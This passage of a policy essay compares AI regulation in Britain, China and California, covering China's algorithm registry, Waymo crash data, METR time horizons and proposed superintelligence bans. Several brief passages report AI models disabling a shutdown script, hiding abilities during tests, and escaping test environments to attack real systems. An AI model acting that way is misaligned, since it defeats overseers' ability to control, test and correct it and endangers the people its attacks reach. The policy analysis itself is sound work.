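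But a bill introduced only after the summit would probably not become law before 2028, while Anthropic needed only about two months in 2026 to get from Mythos to Mythos 5. Burnham himself accepted that governments could not wait for the summit before acting. Some of what the business committee wants needs no foreign agreement. Parliament could require developers operating in Britain, including Google DeepMind in London, to report incidents and give the institute's testers access. Britain would also have a better case for asking other countries to accept independent checks if it already required them itself.

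The government has a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham acknowledged that it does not fully deal with AI. If an AI agent escaped from a test and attacked a British hospital, the hospital would have to report the attack within a day, but British law would still not require the agent's developer to report the escape. The bill also may not cover government departments. A cyberattack, apparently aided by AI, had just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Ministers have promised only to review whether the new rules should apply to public services.

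Putting the compact first makes even less sense for ordinary automated decisions. Britain does not need China's consent to give the applicant in Leeds a regulator she can complain to, or to make a department publish how its software selects benefit claims.

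## China: rules for each application and a plan for adoption

Chinese companies make many of the best models that anyone can download, so Burnham's compact would have little effect without China's agreement. China has no general AI law yet, but it has had binding rules for particular AI services since 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads on most of them. The government also urges companies to use AI in its economic plans. Foreign analysts disagree about whether the leadership is also pursuing AGI.

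### One kind of service at a time

| Year | Service | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Companies file their algorithms with the regulator |
| 2023 | Synthetic media, such as face-swap videos | Suppliers of the technology file as well |
| 2023 | Generative AI for the public | In practice, officials test many models before release |
| 2025 | AI-generated content | Labels |
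| 2026 | Human-like companions | Rules for a product that raises fears of emotional dependence |

Each set of rules followed a product that already worried officials or the public. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) names face-swap apps and investigative journalism among the influences on the rules.

Regulating one application at a time is fast. The CAC published draft rules on AI companions on 27 December 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* Five agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July, the law firm Latham & Watkins reports. The rules went from draft to binding in 200 days, while the EU's duties for hiring software will have taken more than six and a half years. This comparison overstates China's advantage, because a rule for one product is easier to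 write than a law for all of them, and the Chinese agencies didn't need a parliament's approval.

Regulators can also reuse what they have built. The filing system for recommendation algorithms later served for synthetic media and then for chatbots.

The drawback is that a new product may have no suitable rules until officials write some. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the earlier rules gave only limited guidance on AI agents and companions. The rules also overlap. For example, an app might offer a virtual boyfriend who chats, sends pictures of himself and suggests other characters to meet. It could fall under all five sets of rules in the table, although one general-purpose model may perform nearly all of these functions.

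### Filing a recommendation feed

Suppose a company in Hangzhou launches a short-video app whose algorithm picks the next clip. The 2022 rules, which DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) translates in full, require a filing if the service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". A popular video app would almost certainly qualify. The procedure is as follows:

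1. Within 10 working days of launch, the company reports its name, the form of the service, its field of use and the type of algorithm. It adds a self-assessment and the text it intends to publish.
2. If the papers are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to register the algorithm and issue a filing number. If they are not, it must explain why it is refusing.
3. The company displays the number in the app, with a link to the public entry.
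4. If any of the filed information changes, the company updates it within 10 working days.

The app could run for eight weeks before the regulator answered, so this filing is closer to registration than to prior approval.

In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) used the registry's user manual to work out what companies have to disclose. The Hangzhou company would have to name every dataset it used to train the algorithm, give the source of each, say whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and upload its security self-assessment. It apparently would not have to hand over the code.

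The public gets much less. Weibo, a social network, publishes a "hot search" list of popular topics, and its registry entry describes the ranking roughly like this:

score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate

Sheehan and Du point out that an outsider could have guessed this. Without definitions or numbers for the four quantities, users cannot tell whether a topic dropped off the list because people lost interest or because somebody removed it. The regulator may not understand much more than users do. Employees of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials.

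The rules give users the right to switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags an app has attached to them. If an algorithm has a major influence on someone's interests, the company must give that person an explanation. The rules also require delivery platforms to protect couriers' pay and rest when software assigns their work, and forbid shops from using customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices.

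A company that fails to file can expect a warning and a deadline for filing. If it refuses to comply or the case is serious, the regulator can fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, at most about $14,000. The fine would be trivial for a large platform, but the regulator must also suspend updates to the service, which could ruin a video app.

### Control of what people read

The condition for filing shows that the state was worried about algorithms that influence public opinion. A bank would probably not have to file a loan-scoring model, which can harm thousands of people without influencing public opinion. A government department would probably not have to file software like Robodebt's either, because it sent people debt notices and did not make recommendations.

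The rules on hot search lists reflect the same priority. They forbid platforms such as Weibo from manipulating the lists to influence public opinion. But they also require platforms to set up ways for staff to intervene by hand, and to serve the state's purposes by promoting content that fits "mainstream value orientations" in places that include hot searches.

DigiChina's comparison of the draft and final texts supports the same conclusion. The final version added a ban on fake news made by algorithms and a licence requirement for online news, and dropped a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags". The Chinese registry gives citizens no information they can use to check for bias, whereas New York's hiring law, despite its many faults, at least lets an applicant read a published ratio for her group.

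The desire for political control probably also explains much of why China moved so quickly. It already had an internet regulator with wide powers over platforms, and recommendation algorithms select what hundreds of millions of people read. Sheehan and Du compare the registry to China's early attempts to control the internet, which looked clumsy until officials had learned enough to tighten them. A government without that motive might have waited longer. If it copied the registry to protect borrowers and benefit claimants, it would need a different test for which algorithms must be registered.

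### When filing became testing

The 2023 rules for generative AI refer to the same filing system, but officials apply them much more strictly. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous author Bit Wise, draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers who guided companies through the process in 2024. They described an ordinary filing that is largely a formality, followed by a second one for most chatbots and image generators open to the public. In the second, the company submits its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data, and gives officials accounts so they can try the model before release.

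If the officials dislike the results, the company retrains the model and the officials test it again. The CAC had accepted 190 models by August 2024, but it does not publish failures. One lawyer said a company cannot really fail because it can always adjust the model and try again.

Legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has described this as registration, while Sheehan thinks regulators have made it more like licensing by withholding acceptance until they are satisfied. For public chatbots, Sheehan's description fits the lawyers' accounts better, because a company that can't launch without the regulator's acceptance in effect needs permission. Since the regulator never formally refuses, the company may have no decision to challenge.

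Chinese officials can therefore examine a model before launch and hold it back, which Britain's AI Security Institute has no power to do. But the people Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the tests were mostly about content. The rules require chatbots' output to reflect "core socialist values". A model that declines to discuss the Tiananmen protests of 1989 could pass and still be able to break into a hospital's network. The government could add tests for hacking or deception without building a new system, but the filing would still come too late to stop a model that escaped during training.

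The procedure may have changed since those interviews. In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to make filing cheaper for companies. According to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), overall enforcement has intensified in 2026, mainly because of the labelling rules and new rules for particular industries.

### AI Plus

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued AI Plus, a plan to spread AI through the economy and society. It covers science, industry, consumption, public administration and international cooperation, and sets milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. It encourages companies to organise themselves around AI from the start and to sell models and agents as services.

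On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that practical applications should drive technical innovation during the current five-year plan. According to the state news agency Xinhua, the commission will give priority to applications in mining, work at heights and disaster relief. These are sensible choices, because a machine that goes into an unstable mine can save lives even if it can do nothing else. The commission is also setting up bases where companies can try out AI for factories, energy, transport and health care.

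Six days later the industry ministry and five other government bodies named 34 factories as candidates for a top grade of "intelligent factory". Xinhua reports that the factories use AI in more than 70% of their applications and have developed over 1,000 industrial agents, or about 30 per factory. These factories are hand-picked showcases, so we can infer little about ordinary ones from the figures. Like Estonia's target of 50 kratts, the figures also don't measure results, since a factory could run 30 agents without making better or cheaper goods.

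### Does China want AGI?

In *China's AI Strategy*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) argues that American officials are preoccupied with AGI while Chinese officials want to spread AI through the economy as fast as possible. His main evidence is an April 2025 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. The official account emphasised an "application-oriented" approach, and President Xi Jinping listed China's advantages as data, a complete industrial system, many uses for AI and a huge market. Rinehart also cites a report on the 2024 session of China's legislature, where most delegates treated AGI as a distant goal, though some had called for a moonshot a year earlier.

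Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Jamestown Foundation), argues that China can pursue both AI applications and AGI. He thinks the Party is doing so because applications bring money and legitimacy now, while frontier research could give China an AGI of its own. He traces the AGI goal to a 2017 national plan that included research on the theory of general AI. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI, and in 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI".

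Both writers rely on the April 2025 meeting, but Rinehart emphasises the words about applications, while Johnson emphasises Xi's call to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" and to make advances in basic theory. None of these phrases mentions AGI. Xi seems to have asked for both research and adoption, which fits Johnson's account a little better, but he could want better basic research without believing it will produce AGI.

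Johnson's evidence is strongest for the city of Beijing. The institute's purpose is to build agents with the core mental abilities of a human being, which goes beyond what industrial applications such as running a cement works require. His case is weaker for the national government. He writes that AI Plus "effectively designated applied AGI" as a benchmark, but the passages he quotes are about agents, foundation models and intelligent devices. The Chinese term he translates as AGI can also refer to general-purpose models, and it probably did at a 2023 contest in Anhui province, which was about innovative applications and offered subsidies to projects that set up locally. He also quotes the head of Alibaba, who called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, but Alibaba sells cloud computing and its chief executive does not speak for the State Council.

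The problem with Rinehart's article is its age. He wrote it in May 2025, before AI Plus, and relied heavily on what delegates had thought more than a year earlier. Opinions about AGI have changed quickly everywhere since then. The planning agency's November 2026 statement does support him, because it again put applications first.

How the state divides its scarce computing power would be better evidence on this question than more speeches. Reserving the best chips for a few enormous training runs that would earn nothing for years would support Johnson's view, while giving them to hospitals and factories to run existing models would support Rinehart's. But US chip controls would push China towards applications whatever its leaders wanted, so what they did after the shortage eased would be stronger evidence. A national deadline for reaching some level of general ability, similar to the adoption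 deadlines in AI Plus, would also be hard to explain on Rinehart's account.

For now, adoption is the national government's better-documented priority. Some cities, institutes and companies aim to build AGI, and the government tolerates and partly funds their efforts. Johnson is right that the government is not indifferent to AGI. It also takes the dangers of very capable AI seriously, though a country could do that without trying to build it.

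### Loss of control and frontier models

China's national AI safety framework first described a loss of human control over AI in September 2024. It said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence.

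TC260, a national standards committee, drafted the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the CAC's guidance. This third version came out in September 2026, and much of its discussion is about the present. It lists unexpected behaviour among the inherent risks of models, citing models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. The preface says that AI is already showing signs of improving itself and that people should monitor whether they can still foresee and control its direction.

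Chinese models have shown such behaviour too. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

The framework overlaps substantially with the EU's Code of Practice but has less force. Law professor Wen Yuheng, interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says it is not mandatory, although regulators may use it as a benchmark. The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents are more specific. Developers are supposed to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

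Binding rules may follow. A foreign ministry official said in August that China was speeding up research on a broader AI law. According to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports, the planning agency announced in November that it was working on laws for data, computing power and algorithms, and on safety standards covering AI from development to use. The summary gives no timetable.

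China's most concrete step on frontier models so far is a proposal to control exports. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The draft would ban exports of technology for AI-driven malicious code and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft would also restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters. The consultation closed on 15 November. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting anything on the draft list, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so by 22 October, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

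This is a model-based rule, but it can produce the opposite result to the EU's compute threshold. A model that has 2.1 trillion parameters, uses only 40 billion of them for each token and is trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about a third of the computation that triggers the EU's rule. China would still restrict its export if all its parameters count. The 400-billion-parameter model that exceeded the EU's threshold would fall far below China's threshold.

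The commerce ministry said one reason for the list was to keep AI under human control, but the exemptions make that hard to accept as the main purpose. Foreigners could still use a restricted model through a website or an app, which at least lets its developer cut off a dangerous customer. But a company would need a licence to install the model on a foreign customer's servers, while it could get almost automatic approval to publish the same model for anyone in the world to download.

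## What rules for bounded systems do well and what they miss

China's rules for AI companions went from draft to binding in 200 days, partly because everyone involved knew what a companion app does. When a law covers a known task, its drafters can usually say who might get hurt, who is responsible and what a good result would look like. Drafters of policy for general AI lack much of this information.

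### Why governments start with known tasks

Bounded systems have already harmed people, and the victims can testify. Australian officials could count the false debts raised by the automated Robodebt scheme, so anyone proposing a safeguard could estimate how many people it would protect and what it would cost. Nobody can make such an estimate for superintelligence. But a government that waits for documented harm before acting is in effect choosing to let some people get hurt first.

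Existing institutions also handle bounded systems fairly well. Financial regulators already oversee banks that lend unfairly, and discrimination law already applies to employers that reject disabled applicants. These institutions work less well when the person the law holds responsible could not have prevented the harm, as when a shopkeeper's AI office assistant starts ranking job applicants without being asked.

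Many mistakes by bounded systems are also reversible. A department can pay a benefit it wrongly refused, and an employer can reconsider an application, so a government can learn by trial and error with limited harm. But officials who call a decision reversible often mean only that they can change the record, which may not undo the harm. Robodebt's refunds came too late for some families, and compensation cannot give Dutch parents back the time their children spent in care.

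The best argument for small countries to write rules about uses of AI is that these are the only AI rules they can enforce alone. Estonia can decide what software its agencies use and what an agent may do on its public websites, but it cannot inspect a laboratory in San Francisco. Most governments are in the same position. California is an exception because many of the leading AI companies are there, 32 of the world's top 50 by Governor Gavin Newsom's count in 2024.

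### Driverless cars, where measurement works

California also has the clearest example of a regulator measuring an autonomous system. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and offering them to the public. A company must state the conditions its cars can handle, such as types of road, speeds and weather. It can start with easy conditions and ask for harder ones later.

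Anyone with the data can compare driverless cars with human drivers, because miles and crashes mean the same thing for both. Waymo did this for 271 million driverless miles. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes its result that the cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Together, the 82% reduction and the 841 fewer crashes imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo's cars and about 1,026 for human drivers.

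A company's analysis of its own product needs checking, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that American insurers fund, has checked Waymo's. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports a study comparing about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles that people drove in the same places and years. Waymo's rate of crashes that a person would typically report to the police was 68% lower. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), almost exactly what Waymo found over a longer period.

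The size of the reduction is uncertain. Carrier Management (2026) reports that only 64 of the crashes in the study involved a Waymo car operating without a driver. By a rough calculation, chance alone could have moved that number to anywhere between 48 and 80, so the true reduction could be from about 60% to 76%. Results also varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers.

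Even Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to compare deaths. In the United States, a little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over that distance.

*Rise of the machines* could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because it had no mileage figures for other companies. It also had to classify the crashes from written descriptions, a method it calls unsustainable as fleets grow. A narrow task makes measurement possible, but regulators still have to require companies to report the data.

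A good average can also hide a particular fault. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 on 5 November 2026. Nobody was hurt. Another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Six days after the construction incident, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. The insurance institute's study could not have revealed this problem, because its data ended before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public.

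The DMV acted before anyone died, and it took away only the part of the permit that had caused trouble. Waymo's cars kept running on city streets, where they have a good record. The American government could not restrict Fable 5 this narrowly in June. Its order in effect took the model away from everyone, including people who used it for harmless tasks such as writing birthday cards.

California passed its first driverless-car law in 2012, years before the public could hail such a car. Governments can therefore make rules for a narrow system before it is in public use. Legislators did not have to foresee problems such as construction zones, because they told the DMV to write the detailed rules, and it could add conditions as the technology developed.

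### Harm with no regulated use to attach to

A general-purpose model has no standard unit of use, like miles driven for a car, over which to measure its error rate. An assessor would have to decide how many tax questions, medical questions and computer programs to include, and could get almost any average by changing the mixture. She could measure each use separately, as the EU's AI Act requires for hiring and credit, but customers will keep finding uses that nobody has measured.

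Some harm can also arise before an AI system has any customers. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, examined how much AI speeds up AI research inside one company. According to Mowshowitz's commentary on the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase.

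No list of high-risk uses covers a developer using its own model to write software. If a generation of models with a hidden fault helped build the next, the fault might spread before a hospital or employer had bought anything. Outsiders would also have trouble finding out. Anthropic gave METR unusual access but redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", to avoid helping its competitors. That reason is understandable for a company, but the redactions leave the public unable to check the conclusion.

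In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked another company. This harm also occurred outside any regulated use, because OpenAI was still testing the models. CNAS, which had published the advice to stop obsessing over AGI a year earlier, published a commentary in which other researchers called the escape a warning shot for Washington.

The freeway ban depended on people noticing the fault before it killed anyone, and on the state being able to get the cars off the freeway. A developer might not notice a fault in a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. If a model's first serious failure were to help someone start an epidemic, it could kill more people than all the car crashes in California. And regulators cannot recall a model that members of the public have already downloaded. These differences don't make a catastrophe likely, but they make a good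 record with cars weak evidence that trial and error will work for the most capable models.

### How far AI moves while a law is in preparation

Law changes slowly compared with AI, and METR's measurements allow a rough calculation of how slowly. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of 228 tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and computer security. An AI model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not the time the AI spends on them, which is usually much shorter.

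Suppose a law takes four years from the first proposal to binding duties, and that the time horizon doubles every seven months, the long-run rate that METR first reported in 2025. The horizon then grows by this factor:

2^(48 ÷ 7) = 2^6.9 ≈ 116

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks and found faster growth among recent models, so a seven-month doubling time now looks too long. The table applies the new estimates to the same four years. The last column starts from METR's measurement of 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model, and assumes a 40-hour week.

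| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in four years | Horizon after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, rounded | 7 months | 116 times | 15 working weeks |
| Long-run trend, exact | 196 days | 175 times | 23 working weeks |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | About 2,300 times | 6 working years |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | About 87,000 times | 230 working years |

The last row is suspect, since nobody could time a person on a task that takes 230 years. Small differences in the doubling time also produce very different results over four years. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 131-day estimate runs from 107 to 161 days, which means four-year growth of between about 540 and nearly 13,000 times.

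The measurements themselves have limits too:

- People had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and METR estimated the length of the others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.
- Equal multiples are not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.
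- A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, nevertheless found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.
- Half the time is not often enough for many jobs. METR (2026) notes that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% before automating them is worthwhile.

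The tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, because a computer can check the answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's tests in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tests included longer and more open-ended tasks. Exponential growth continued for some abilities, but models were worse at tasks that needed judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the tests useful.

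The gap may be very large in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected tasks were 33 times as long as those AI could handle at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those it could handle at Google.

If that gap stayed the same size, it would only delay the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 131 days each, AI systems would reach a given task length on real work about 22 months later than projected. Legislators would have more time, though still less than half of the four years. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the calculation overstates the speed of the trend as well as its starting point.

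A hundredfold increase over four years is therefore a reasonable warning about computer work with checkable answers, but a poor forecast of AI in general. It also matters more for some laws than for others. A ban on discrimination in hiring will make just as much sense when AI can do a year's work instead of an hour's, but a list of techniques, a fixed compute threshold or a definition of "agent" can become outdated while parliament is still debating it.

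The best answer to slow legislation is a law that lets someone act quickly later. The DMV issued its order six days after the incident on Highway 101. It could move that fast because it already had the power to change a permit and did not have to ask the legislature to define a construction zone. In those six days, the length of tasks AI can complete would have grown by about 3%, assuming it doubles every 131 days.

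### California's two frontier bills

California is the most direct test of whether to regulate uses or models, because the same governor vetoed one model-based bill, SB 1047, and signed another a year later. SB 1047 would have required the developers it covered to write safety plans and have a way to turn off models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

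In a message to the state senate explaining his decision, Newsom (2024) wrote that focusing on the largest models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions, using sensitive data or operating in a high-risk setting, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

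The complaint about small models is valid, as OpenAI's o1-mini had just shown, but it is an argument for covering more models. California Compute, a website that defends the bill, replied that legislators could have passed it and then widened its scope.

The complaint about basic functions is less convincing. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill dealt with whether a model was safe enough to release, and that once a developer had settled this, people could use the model for any function. If a restaurant used a very large model to write its menu, SB 1047 would have required nothing from the restaurant. The developer would have had duties whether or not the restaurant used the model, because the same model might help somebody attack a power grid.

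Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and asked for rules based on evidence about where AI was heading. A group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, reported to him in June 2025. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

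| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | More than 10²⁶ training operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Write it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No general ban on risky releases |
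| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Ability to shut down the model | Required | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

Newsom's objections to SB 1047 apply almost as well to SB 53. The new law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it misses small models that are dangerous, and it ignores whether a customer is sorting job applications or writing menus. The model-based trigger was therefore probably not what he minded most. He accepted it once the duties were lighter and a panel he had chosen had studied the subject. Congress's failure to pass a law presumably also helped, since his veto message had said that a California-only approach might be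 justified in that case.

SB 53 covers some of the harm that rules about uses miss. Large developers must assess the risk of catastrophe from models they use internally and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. But a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures somebody. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely, but a developer could argue that a particular escape did not fit it. A fine of $1 million is only 1% of the training cost at which SB 1047 would have applied.

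California regulates both narrow systems and frontier AI. Two days after Newsom signed SB 53, state regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect, applying ordinary discrimination law to hiring software of any size.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay by two computer scientists for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known case for concentrating on ordinary policy. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They use "normal" to describe today's AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it. They expect AI to have large effects, but over decades, because hospitals, courts and factories have to reorganise before they can benefit from a new tool.

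They also distinguish intelligence from power. A model that is brilliant at planning may still be unable to move money or switch off a pump unless somebody gives it access. People can therefore control AI without working out how to give it the right goals, by limiting its access, monitoring it, auditing it and installing automatic shut-offs, much as engineers do with other dangerous machinery.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about policy does not depend on being certain that AI will be a normal technology. Suppose a government fears superintelligence and lets only three companies build advanced models. If superintelligence is near, there are fewer places where it could go wrong. But if AI turns out to be normal, the government has given three companies enormous power and made every hospital depend on them, so one stolen password could affect the whole country. Restrictions designed for superintelligence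 would, in their words, "make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology".

The essay favors policies that reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning the ability to absorb failures and recover. Secure computers and good backups help a hospital whether the attacker is a teenager, a criminal with an AI agent or an escaped model. This is the strongest part of the essay, because these measures help even if its prediction is wrong.

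Critics have responded to both the prediction and the policy. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but thinks the more important question is whether AI could do more than any earlier technology to change what it means to be human. That may be true, but it gives legislators little guidance. METR's assessment of Anthropic is a more useful reply. Hospitals may take decades to reorganise, but an AI company can adopt its own tools within days, so AI research could speed up long before the rest of the economy does.

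Resilience also has limits. Backups help a hospital recover from a cyberattack, but they do not help people who have died in an epidemic. A critic could add that a country can repeal an unnecessary restriction but cannot take back a system that has escaped control. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, that concentrated power is also hard to take back, is fair. The disagreement then depends on how likely each disaster is, which nobody can reliably estimate.

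Much frontier regulation is milder than the measures Narayanan and Kapoor warn about. Incident reports, whistleblower protection and tests of unreleased models reduce uncertainty without limiting AI to three companies. Their argument against a licensing monopoly is strong, but it gives little reason to oppose a law like SB 53.

### Proposals to ban superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controlled, and until the public strongly supported building it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

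The case for the ban on superintelligence starts from the possibility that people could not correct a mistake. A regulator can pull a bad car off the freeway because it understands roads better than the car does. A superintelligence would by definition be better than the regulator at nearly everything, including predicting attempts to stop it. If nobody knows how to control such a system, its builders should have to show that they can control it before they build it, just as drug companies must show that a drug is safe before they sell it. The ban would still allow narrow systems, such as AI that designs proteins or reads scans. It would also end once its conditions were met, so it is less extreme than its critics sometimes suggest.

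Opponents reply that regulators would have to recognise superintelligence before it existed. No agreed test separates an advanced general AI from a superintelligence, and a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it. Some also expect a ban to slow useful science and lead developers to continue the work in secret. The statement also doesn't specify whether public support would have to be shown by a referendum, an opinion poll or a vote in parliament.

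A legislature could avoid the problem of definition by limiting training compute, which officials can measure in advance. But better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability to about a third each year, by the estimate that applies to the EU's threshold. Suppose a government decides that models trained with 10²⁷ operations are too dangerous. To keep blocking the same abilities, it would have to lower the limit by a factor of 3⁴, or 81, over four years:

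10²⁷ ÷ 81 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵

This is just above the EU's compute threshold, which many existing models have already exceeded. A ban that at first covered a handful of giant training runs would gradually extend to a large part of the industry, unless researchers met its safety condition first. Supporters could accept that, and a few years' delay might be very valuable if safety researchers used the time well, but they should count the ban's growing reach as one of its drawbacks.

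Some legislators have proposed banning superintelligence. In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a similar one in the United States. No government has enacted such a ban. Sobel's is a private member's bill, and these seldom become law without the government's support.

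A ban in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to continue, so it would need an agreement including at least the United States and China. Each would want proof that the other was obeying. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity fairly easily, but they would also have to find out what companies were doing with models they already had. METR's experience at Anthropic is discouraging, because even a company that invited reviewers in would not let them publish most of their best evidence.

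## Where attention, money and staff go

Parliaments have limited time, and governments have limited money and very few engineers who can test an AI model. When Alex Sobel introduced his bill to ban superintelligence, for example, he could instead have introduced one to help people whom software had wrongly accused of benefit fraud. Critics have argued since 2023 that concern about superintelligence diverts time, money and staff from people whom AI is already harming.

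### The distraction claim and its opposite

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A well-known reply, the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, came a month later. It argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

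Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had already complained of science fiction "dressed up as science" and asked people to focus on present problems. Timnit Gebru called the talk of extinction a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI. Joy Buolamwini, known for her research on racial bias in face recognition, said the talk shifted resources and legislators' attention. Her claim is the easiest to check because budgets and laws are recorded.

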